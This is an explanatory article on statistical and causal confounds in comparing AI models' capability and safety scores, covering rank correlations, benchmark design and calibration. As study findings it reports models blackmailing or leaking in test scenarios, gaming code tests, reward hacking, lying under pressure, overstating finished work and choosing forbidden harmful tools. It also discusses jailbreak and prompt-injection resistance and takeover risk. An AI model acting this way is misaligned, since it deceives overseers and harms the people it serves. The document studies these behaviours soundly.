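# Confounds in comparing the capability and safety of AI models

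## What can make capability and safety move together across models?

Comparisons of AI models often give each model two scores, one for how well it does hard tasks and one for how well it behaves when someone asks it to do harm or leaves it room to cheat. Across many models, the two scores sometimes rise together, sometimes move in opposite directions, and sometimes show no pattern. A pattern alone isn't enough to tell whether capability makes models safer or more dangerous. Companies decide which models to build, how much safety work each one gets and which ones to release to the public, and researchers decide which tests to run. Any of these decisions can produce a pattern even if capability has no influence on behaviour. Such rival explanations are called confounds.

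Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or, as "agents", operate software tools.

### Capability scores, safety scores and panels

A capability score measures how well a model does difficult tasks in general. Researchers usually calculate it from several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most, and used that sum as the capability score. Among 26 chat models, it captured 70.8% of the variation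 in the table. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. Zero is the average of the models in the table, so a model's score depends on which other models are included.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used a simpler measure of capability, the average of rescaled results on two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They warn that both benchmarks measure static knowledge and leave out planning and tool use, so a model can score high on this measure and still be a poor agent.

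A safety score measures how well a model behaves on a safety test, and here a higher score always means safer. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the usual test starts with a list of prompts that request unsafe information or illegal advice. A judge then marks each reply as safe or unsafe. The judge may be an evaluator that comes with the benchmark or a separate model such as Meta's LlamaGuard, which also names the category of risk. Most researchers have counted a refusal as safe, though some now also ask whether the refusal is helpful, for instance whether the model explains it. Many tests instead report the share of attacks that succeeded. Ren and colleagues converted these figures to the share that failed, because otherwise the correlation with capability would have the wrong sign.

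To do well on a capability test, a model must be able to find the correct answers. A safety test measures what a model does with the abilities it has, so a model can do well without much ability. Giving the same answer to every question on a four-option exam earns about a quarter of the marks, while a model that refuses everything gets full marks on a list of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues worked out an example for R-Judge, a benchmark in which the model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

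Safety benchmarks can also partly measure capability, because a model that lacks the ability to do harm can look safe. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same study, gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

The panel is the set of models that a study compares. Wang and colleagues began with 22 models from nine organisations and later extended some of their tests to 41 models from twelve. A panel includes only models that researchers can access and that can complete the tests, so it is not a random sample of all possible models. Of the original 22, only 19 have AgentHarm scores, because that benchmark requires tool calling, and only 18 have usable scores on all three of the study's main benchmarks. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their correlations among benchmarks as descriptions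 of the models they tested, not of AI models in general.

### Spearman's rho

Most of these studies summarise the pattern in a panel with Spearman's rho, a correlation computed on ranks. It runs from −1, when the safety order is the exact reverse of the capability order, to +1, when the two orders agree. Take five invented models, with rank 5 for the highest score:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
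|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With *n* models and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Five models can be ranked by safety in only 120 orders, and eight of those give a rank correlation (rho) with capability of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this high about one time in fifteen. Small samples cause the same problem in real comparisons. Wang and colleagues first found a rho of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a rho of at least 0.5 in either direction.

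Rho also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, because it uses only ranks. A model that beats its neighbour by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that doubles its neighbour's score. Ties are another problem. Wang and colleagues scored 22 models on a jailbreak test, which uses wording meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Eleven of the models refused every request and so tied for the top rank, and Wang and colleagues had to average over three jailbreak wordings to spread the models out.

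Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, and they call any correlation under 0.4 low. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.7 therefore tracks the capability benchmarks about as closely as they track each other.

### Three readings of a correlation

Some people think more capable models tend to behave better, because much bad behaviour comes from misreading what people want and a more capable model misreads less. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case, using "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developer intends. According to the post, developers keep applying more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes), and the models "just get better at following developer intent".

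One of the contributor's examples is an experiment in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT bought shares on inside information while its managers pressed it for results. The contributor thinks the agent reasonably guessed that the managers wanted the trade, and cites a finding that strongly worded instructions for or against the misconduct push its rate close to 100% or 0%. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues more cautiously that more capable models are also more aligned on multiple measures, but that the improvement falls short of what the higher stakes demand.

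Not everyone agrees that capability and safety move together. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Testing models with short harmful requests would reveal hardly any of this, so whether the two move together may depend on which behaviour the safety score covers.

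Greenblatt is also a good representative of the view that capability raises the risk from misalignment. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* he gives three reasons:

- Models that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to end up strategically deceiving their developers without anyone noticing.
- People will use more capable models more, with less supervision and with more power to act.
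- A more capable model that did turn against its developers would have a better chance of succeeding.

Only the first of these concerns the model's own dispositions, which safety tests try to measure. The other two would hold even if every model on the plot had the same safety score. Greenblatt roughly guesses that, without special precautions, AIs able to triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. For AIs just able to fully automate that research, he guesses 25%. He calls all such numbers very uncertain. Much of the optimists' case could still be right, because safety scores could rise with capability while the total danger also rises.

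The remaining interpretation is that neither capability nor safety determines the other. Its usual source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), agents at almost every level of intelligence could in principle pursue almost any ultimate aim. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this is a claim about logical possibility, so the thesis leaves open how capability and safety will correlate in the models that companies actually build.

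### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Choosing among these readings requires asking how a model's behaviour would change if only its capability changed. A correlation is an artifact if it comes from how people made, chose or measured the models, and capability has no effect on behaviour. Three terms from causal inference help here.

A confounder affects both things being compared, which makes them move together or in opposite directions. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the link should largely disappear.

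A mediator is a step on the path by which one variable affects another. For example, rain causes car accidents partly by making roads slippery. Comparing only equally slippery roads would make rain look nearly harmless, because it would remove most of the effect being measured. A mediator and a confounder can both correlate with the two variables being studied, and they differ only in the direction of causation.

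A collider is a variable affected by both of the things being compared, and selecting on it creates a correlation between them. Suppose that cooking quality and location are unrelated among new restaurants, but a restaurant survives only if at least one of them is good. Surviving restaurants in bad locations must then cook well, while those in good locations may not, so among the survivors the food is worse on average in good locations.

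### The causal diagram

Now picture eight boxes with arrows between them, each arrow meaning "affects". The boxes are capability, safety behaviour (what the model really tends to do), the measured safety score, developer resources, safety work, the training recipe (the data, methods and order of steps in training), the release date and the release decision. The plausible arrows are these:

- **Capability → safety behaviour.** This is the arrow in dispute, and it could carry a plus or a minus sign.
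- **Safety behaviour → measured safety score.** A safety test is useful to the extent that this arrow is strong.
- **Capability → measured safety score.** A model may fail at a harmful task, or recognise that it is in a test, and so score as safer than it is.
- **Developer resources → capability, and developer resources → safety work.** Money buys computing power for training and also pays for safety staff.
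- **Safety work → safety behaviour.** Greenblatt, in a remark that Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes, judges misalignment risk to be "very elastic to how much people try".
- **Capability → safety work.** A developer may take more care over a model because it is powerful.
- **Training recipe → capability, and training recipe → safety behaviour.** Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, notes in *Alignment is not solved* that early models with heavy reinforcement learning showed worrying signs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests for its code and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations.
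- **Release date → training recipe, capability and safety work.** Later models inherit better methods of every kind.
- **Capability → release decision, and measured safety score → release decision.** A company weighs both before it lets the public use a model.

A correlation that comes from the first arrow is real, but one that comes only from the confounders (resources, recipe and date) is an artifact. Confounders can also make capability look harmful. If heavy reinforcement learning raises capability and also teaches a model to cheat on tests, more capable models will look worse behaved, even though the recipe is the cause. Part of Greenblatt's first reason has this form, since he expects future gains in capability to come increasingly from training methods that make misalignment more likely. That is a good reason to worry about future models, but a developer who reached the same capability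 with a different recipe might avoid the problem.

The arrow from capability directly to the measured safety score represents a different kind of artifact, in which capability changes the score but not the model's safety. The release decision is a collider because capability and safety can both influence it. Companies choose which models to release, so comparing only public models can distort the correlation between capability and safety or create one.

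Safety work is part of a confounding path when a rich developer spends more on everything. It is a mediator when a developer trains a model more carefully because it sees that the model is powerful. In that case, capability has improved behaviour through the developer's decision. Whether to count this as a link between capability and safety depends on the question. Somebody forecasting how a careful company's next model will behave should count it, but it gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a capable model whose developer skips the safety work.

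These paths can also cancel out. Rho would be near zero if capability had no effect on safety, but also if greater capability made models less safe while better-funded safety work made the same models safer by a similar amount.

The ranks of the five invented models fit more than one explanation. Models A to E might have come out in successive years, while safety methods improved with occasional setbacks. Rho would then be 0.8 even though capability had no effect on safety. Alternatively, one laboratory might have trained all five in the same month, with the same recipe and equal safety work, and the better reasoners might have followed instructions more faithfully. The ranks and rho would be the same. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who trained each model, when and how, and which versions were never released.

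## Do more capable models score as safer?

More capable models sometimes score as safer and sometimes as less safe, depending on which behaviour the safety test covers and which models are compared. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues compared capability with several kinds of behaviour on one panel of models, then repeated two of the tests on a panel almost twice as large. The correlations between capability and those two safety scores ranged from −0.44 to +0.34.

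### One panel, several answers

Wang and colleagues measured capability themselves instead of relying on the figures that developers publish. Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions and the same 198 GPQA questions. The team then measured three things:

- For success at ordinary work, they used 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which the model deals with a simulated customer over several turns.
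- For misconduct, they put the model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Each model made 100 decisions, and its safety score is the share in which it did neither.
- For resistance to jailbreaks, they wrapped 50 forbidden requests in each of three published jailbreak wordings.

Task success is not a safety score, but it gives a useful comparison. The table shows how each result correlated with capability.

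| Behaviour | Original panel (models from 2024–25) | Expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | −0.44 (21 models; −0.85 to +0.09) | −0.16 (40 models; −0.54 to +0.22) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models; +0.03 to +0.60) |

The ranges come from bootstrapping. This method repeatedly draws a random sample of models from the panel, with repeats allowed, recalculates rho for each sample and keeps the middle 95% of the results. For the two figures without a range, a standard approximation gives roughly +0.2 to +0.8 for task success and −0.4 to +0.5 for jailbreaks.

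These ranges are wide. Of the four safety correlations, only the +0.34 has a range that excludes zero, and it barely does. The sample of 21 models is too small to rule out that capability and blackmail are unrelated, even though the −0.44 suggests that more capable models blackmail more.

Comparing two correlations on the same 20 models gives a firmer result. Capability's correlation with task success was 1.00 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking, with a range of 0.49 to 1.48. The gap stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 when the team left out any one developer. So on the original panel, more capable models did their jobs better but did not show a matching improvement in avoiding blackmail and leaking.

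Individual models often went against the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest GPQA score among the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, but it blackmailed or leaked in only 1% of its decisions. Mistral-Large scored below most of those models on GPQA and blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions.

### Adding newer models

As the panel grew, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking shrank, while its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose. Either change could be due to chance, because the range for the change is −0.25 to +0.78 for blackmail and leaking and −0.14 to +0.69 for jailbreaks, and both ranges include zero. The changes therefore don't establish that newer models have broken an earlier pattern in which more capable models misbehaved more.

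Wang and colleagues added models in two batches. Capability and avoiding misconduct correlated at +0.54 across the six models in the July 7 batch, the opposite direction from the original result, and at +0.01 across the 13 models in the July 9 batch. Before collecting results for the July 9 batch, they predicted that the correlation for the whole panel would be between −0.20 and +0.25, with a range that excluded −0.44. It was −0.16, within the predicted bounds, but its range still included −0.44.

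They also checked whether a new mix of developers could explain the shift. They drew many sets of 21 models from the expanded panel, each with the same number of models per developer as the original panel. The median result was −0.17, so the mix of developers alone doesn't account for the change. The 19 new models as a group gave +0.07, which fits a change between generations of models, but the data aren't enough to establish one.

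The team excluded Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models from the results because they either gave usable answers to fewer than half of the capability questions or reasoned without stopping. The team also excluded MiniMax-M3 from the blackmail test because its answers broke off early. An answer that breaks off early contains no blackmail, so including the model could have made it look safe. These rules didn't depend on how safe a model seemed, but the exclusions could still affect rho if models that are hard to test also tend to be unusually safe or unsafe.

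### Why small panels mislead

Across seven models, Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off (rho = −0.64) between safety on AgentHarm and the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared in R-Judge. Neither measure is a capability score. A strong negative correlation could plausibly mean that models that refuse harmful jobs are also suspicious of innocent behaviour. The correlation disappeared at 18 models (rho = +0.02), though that estimate isn't stable either, since leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39.

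A correlation between capability and safety changed in a similar way as the team tested more models. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model cleared correlated with MMLU at +0.85. Across 20 models, the correlation was +0.16. A team that stopped at nine could have reported that more capable models are much better at recognising harmless behaviour.

Some simple mathematics shows why this happens. If two rankings of *n* models have nothing to do with each other, rho still varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

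$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If capability and safety scores are unrelated, rho has a standard deviation of 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 41. Chance results usually fall within two standard deviations of zero, so with seven models, a rho between −0.8 and +0.8 is weak evidence of a relationship. With 41 models, that range narrows to about −0.3 to +0.3.

The earlier finding that a quarter of random seven-model draws reached a rho of at least 0.5 fits this pattern, because seven models with unrelated scores would do so about as often. Such models would produce a rho as strong as −0.64 roughly one time in seven.

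The formula also assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so the 41 models probably provide less evidence than 41 unrelated ones would, and the true uncertainty is larger.

### Models from the same developer

Comparing models from different developers mixes the effect of capability with everything else that differs between them. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated rho separately for each of the six developers with at least four models in the expanded panel.

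| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 | 30 |

The averages are small, but the results differ sharply between developers. The more capable models scored as safer on both tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but less safe on both at Meta, Google and Mistral. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the more capable ones resisted jailbreaks better but blackmailed or leaked more often.

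Any one row is weak evidence. Four models can appear in only 24 orders, and 18 of those give a rho of at least 0.4 in either direction, so a value of −0.40 is almost no evidence of a relationship. Even Mistral's perfect −1.00 would occur by chance one time in 24 if the scores were unrelated. Anthropic's models also scored near the maximum, so their ranks may reflect tiny differences.

The spread among models of similar capability is easier to interpret. On Wang and colleagues' capability score, o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all score about 0.8, well above the panel average of zero. In the blackmail scenarios, o3-mini behaved well 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Among all models with capability scores above 0.4, safety scores range from 0.01 to 1.00 for blackmail and leaking, and from 0.45 to 0.99 for jailbreaks.

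Knowing who made a model is more informative about its safety scores than knowing how capable it is. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each safety score that follows capability, then estimated how much of the remaining variation in ranks is between developers. They found 34% for blackmail and leaking and 57% for jailbreaks. Capability accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks on the expanded panel for blackmail and leaking and about 12% for jailbreaks, calculated by squaring rho. The developer figures don't show that a company's safety work causes the difference, because companies differ in many ways, and MMLU and GPQA may miss differences in capability that matter for agents.

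### The order of models changes with the test

The same model can be the safest on one test and the least safe on another. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but judged only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge to be safe, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence, since the test counts a failed attempt at harm as safe.

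Scoring rules also matter. InjecAgent measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of the 300 items:

- If only valid answers count, it resisted 32% of the attacks, far below the 71% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- If invalid answers count as safe, it resisted 74% and moves ahead of Gemini.
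- If invalid answers count as successful attacks, it resisted 12%.

More capable models gave valid answers more often (rho = +0.55), so how evaluators treat garbled output can change the correlation between capability and safety.

The same answers can correlate differently with capability depending on how they are scored. Across 20 models, MMLU correlated at +0.76 with the official R-Judge score, F1, but at only +0.16 with the share of harmless records labelled safe. F1 rewards catching dangerous records, which takes some skill, whereas a model can label every harmless record correctly by calling everything safe. Tests of similar behaviour agree better. AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, which both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, correlated at +0.72 after adjustment for capability, with a range of +0.17 to +0.97.

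One way to reduce the role of skill is to offer the model a safe and a harmful way of doing the same task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI copying or spreading itself). In each task, the model has two tools that would achieve the same goal. The safe tool keeps returning errors that are not the model's fault. The harmful tool works, but its description warns of the consequences, and the instructions tell the model not to use it. The benchmark then adds pressure, such as a deadline or scarce resources, and records how often the model uses the harmful tool.

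Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time under pressure, the highest rate among the models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate. Both were among the leading models of 2025. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to choose harm, which fits the wide spread among capable models in Wang and colleagues' panel.

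A test in which the choice doesn't depend on skill can still be sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding one. The tool did the same thing and carried the same warnings in both cases. The name affects some models more than others, so renaming a tool could change their ranking.

More recent models show similar disagreement between tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in late 2026, lists results on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes the test items and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, in 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

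GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, lists only OpenAI and Anthropic models in the top seven places, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

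Google's models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers with 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, a buyer who cared only about cheating would start with OpenAI rather than Google.

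Models sometimes rank in the same order on safety as on capability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored better than GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol better than Gemini 4 Neon, on avoiding reward hacking and on both of the tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. If the closed models in a panel are also the more capable ones, this difference alone could produce a positive correlation between capability and safety. The difference could come from the companies' safety work or from filters that a company runs around its own model.

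The tracker's percentages also cover different numbers of attempts. For misuse safeguards, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attack succeeds. For prompt injection, it reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If each independent attack had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 54%. A reader who compared the two figures directly could badly misjudge which weakness is worse.

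Rival companies have found the same disagreement when testing each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes an August 2025 exchange in which Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were more prone to certain jailbreaks than its own. In tests for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. These refusals could raise or lower Claude's score, depending on whether the scorer penalises invented facts or missing answers. Anthropic also acknowledged that its set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks with external tools.

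### What one published correlation can tell a reader

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of rho = +0.34 between capability and jailbreak resistance across 41 models, tested on 50 forbidden requests with three jailbreak wordings. This doesn't prove that more capable models resist jailbreaks better in general. If both scores follow roughly a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will also be the safer one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

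A rho of +0.34 on the jailbreak test is too weak to help much in choosing between two models, so a buyer should look up how those models scored on the behaviour that matters for the job. It can't support a claim about safety in general, because rho across the same panel was −0.16 for blackmail and leaking. It also doesn't show that making a model more capable would make it safer, since rho within individual developers ranged from −0.40 to +0.80 on the same jailbreak test.

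A correlation between capability and safety is also weaker evidence if researchers could have picked it from many. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, has 17 benchmarks that could be compared with capability. If capability were unrelated to all 17 and the results were independent, there would still be about a 58% chance that at least one correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Reporting only that one would make a chance result look like a real relationship.

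Wang and colleagues' near-zero correlation of +0.08 for jailbreaks on the original panel is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. It doesn't prove that capability is irrelevant, just as the correlation of −0.64 across seven models doesn't prove a trade-off.

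## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

Some safety benchmarks rank models in almost the same order as a maths or reading exam would, others rank them in almost the opposite order, and a few have little relation to general capability. A benchmark's loading on capability is how closely its scores follow general capability. If the loading is high, plotting capability against safety scores is almost the same as plotting capability against itself.

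In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how strongly scores on a wide range of safety tests correlate with general capability. They were concerned about "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its score on a safety test go up and advertise the result as safety research, even if nobody had worked on safety.

### Measuring the loading

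Ren and colleagues computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models (models with extra training for conversation). The score of model *i* is $\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is the model's standardised result on benchmark *j* and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. The squared weights must add up to one, since otherwise bigger weights would always make the models' scores differ more. The results are standardised so that benchmarks with widely spread results don't count for more than those with tightly bunched ones. Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated Spearman's rho between the safety and capability scores.

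The capability score is the first principal component of the results, and the 70.8% of the variation that it captures mostly reflects how well the twelve benchmarks agree. If *b* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component captures this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(b-1)r}{b}$$

If twelve benchmarks all had a pairwise correlation of 0.675, the average that Ren and colleagues found, the first principal component would explain 70.2% of the variance in scores. With unrelated benchmarks and a large panel of models, it would explain about 8%. Equal correlations would also give the benchmarks equal weights, so the capability score would rank models exactly as a plain average does. Readers who distrust principal components can therefore think of the score as an average without losing much.

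Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety score with the computation used to train the model, using figures or estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. The capability score and many safety scores come from question-and-answer tests, and this shared format could raise the correlation between them. Training computation doesn't come from a test, so it avoids this problem. The strong correlations barely changed. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated at +0.82 with both capability and computation. Several weaker correlations moved towards zero. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, fell from +0.29 with capability to +0.03 with computation, and the one for resistance to human-written jailbreaks went from −0.31 to −0.15.

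| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday scenarios | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | +0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous half | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
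| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three fields | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about +0.82. ETHICS correlates more strongly with the capability score than four of the twelve benchmarks that make up the score do. One of those four is MATH, a set of maths problems, which correlates with the score at +0.62. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlate strongly with capability.

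WMDP's biology score has a correlation of −0.88 with capability, so it depends on capability as heavily as ETHICS does. The correlation is negative because a model gets a good safety score by not knowing the answers. Ren and colleagues aren't concerned about safetywashing here, because a company can't improve its WMDP score simply by building a stronger model. The dependence is still a problem for plots of capability against safety. An average of ETHICS and WMDP would show almost no correlation with capability, even though both scores depend mostly on what the model knows.

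### Knowing the right answer

A model does well on ETHICS by recognising which actions people consider wrong. More capable models are better at this, as they are at most kinds of comprehension, but a model that recognises a wrong action may still take it. Ren and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that records how much harm an agent does and how much power it seeks. Its measures correlated with capability at about −0.5. However, the scores hardly differed between models, so the correlation may reflect differences too small to matter.

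Small design choices can strongly affect whether a benchmark tracks capability, as the two halves of BBQ, a test of social bias, show. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't give enough information to answer the question, and a biased model answers with a stereotype. In the unambiguous half, the text contains the answer, so the model mainly needs to read carefully. The correlation with capability is −0.37 for the ambiguous half and +0.77 for the unambiguous half. BBQ includes the unambiguous half only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

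A benchmark whose name suggests security may also track general capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a standard set of language exercises, and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to make models answer incorrectly. Scores on the altered questions had a correlation of +0.66 with capability, compared with +0.62 for the unaltered ones, so the changes did not separate robustness from general capability. Results were very different for jailbreaks, which target a model's willingness to help with harm.

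### The Brier score

A scoring formula can make a safety score depend on general capability even when the test items are sound, as happens with calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it gets 70% of answers right when it reports 70% confidence. This is a safety property because people need to know when to distrust an answer.

A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest version, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence *c*, and suppose that a share *a* of them are right. The right answers each contribute (1 − *c*)² and the wrong ones *c*². Their average is

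$$a(1-c)^2+(1-a)c^2=\underbrace{(a-c)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The refinement term doesn't contain the confidence. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

In an invented example, a weak model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right, while a strong model assigns 90% confidence and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the strong model's Brier score is much better. The last row of the table shows the strong model's result if it is overconfident and assigns 100% confidence to every answer.

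| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong, overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model shows no uncertainty on any of the questions it gets wrong, yet it gets a better Brier score than the weak model, whose confidence matches its accuracy. Someone who used the Brier score as a safety score would conclude that capability improves calibration, but in this example the more capable model is worse calibrated.

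Real models show the same pattern. Ren and colleagues reversed the Brier score so that higher means better, and found that it correlated with accuracy at +0.96 across chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice academic exam, and at +0.99 across image-recognition models. They recommend instead the root mean squared calibration error, the square root of the average calibration term alone, which correlated with accuracy at only +0.20 for the chat models and +0.15 for the image models.

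Even with this fix, the calibration error of chat models correlated with accuracy at +0.48 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. That is above the 0.4 cutoff that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. To answer correctly, a model has to know that the misconception is false, so the test rewards knowledge. A model that repeats a myth is lying only if it knows the myth is false. If it believes the myth, it is wrong but honest.

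Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this distinction. (The same researcher, Richard Ren, is first author of both this study and *Safetywashing*.) Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement.
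2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a simple yes or no. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model lied. If the belief matches the truth, the model was accurate.

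Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (correlation +0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, o3-mini in 48.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. In the main comparison, no model was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples. The other responses that weren't lies were evasions or cases in which the model had no consistent belief. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic procedure's labels 86.4% of the time.

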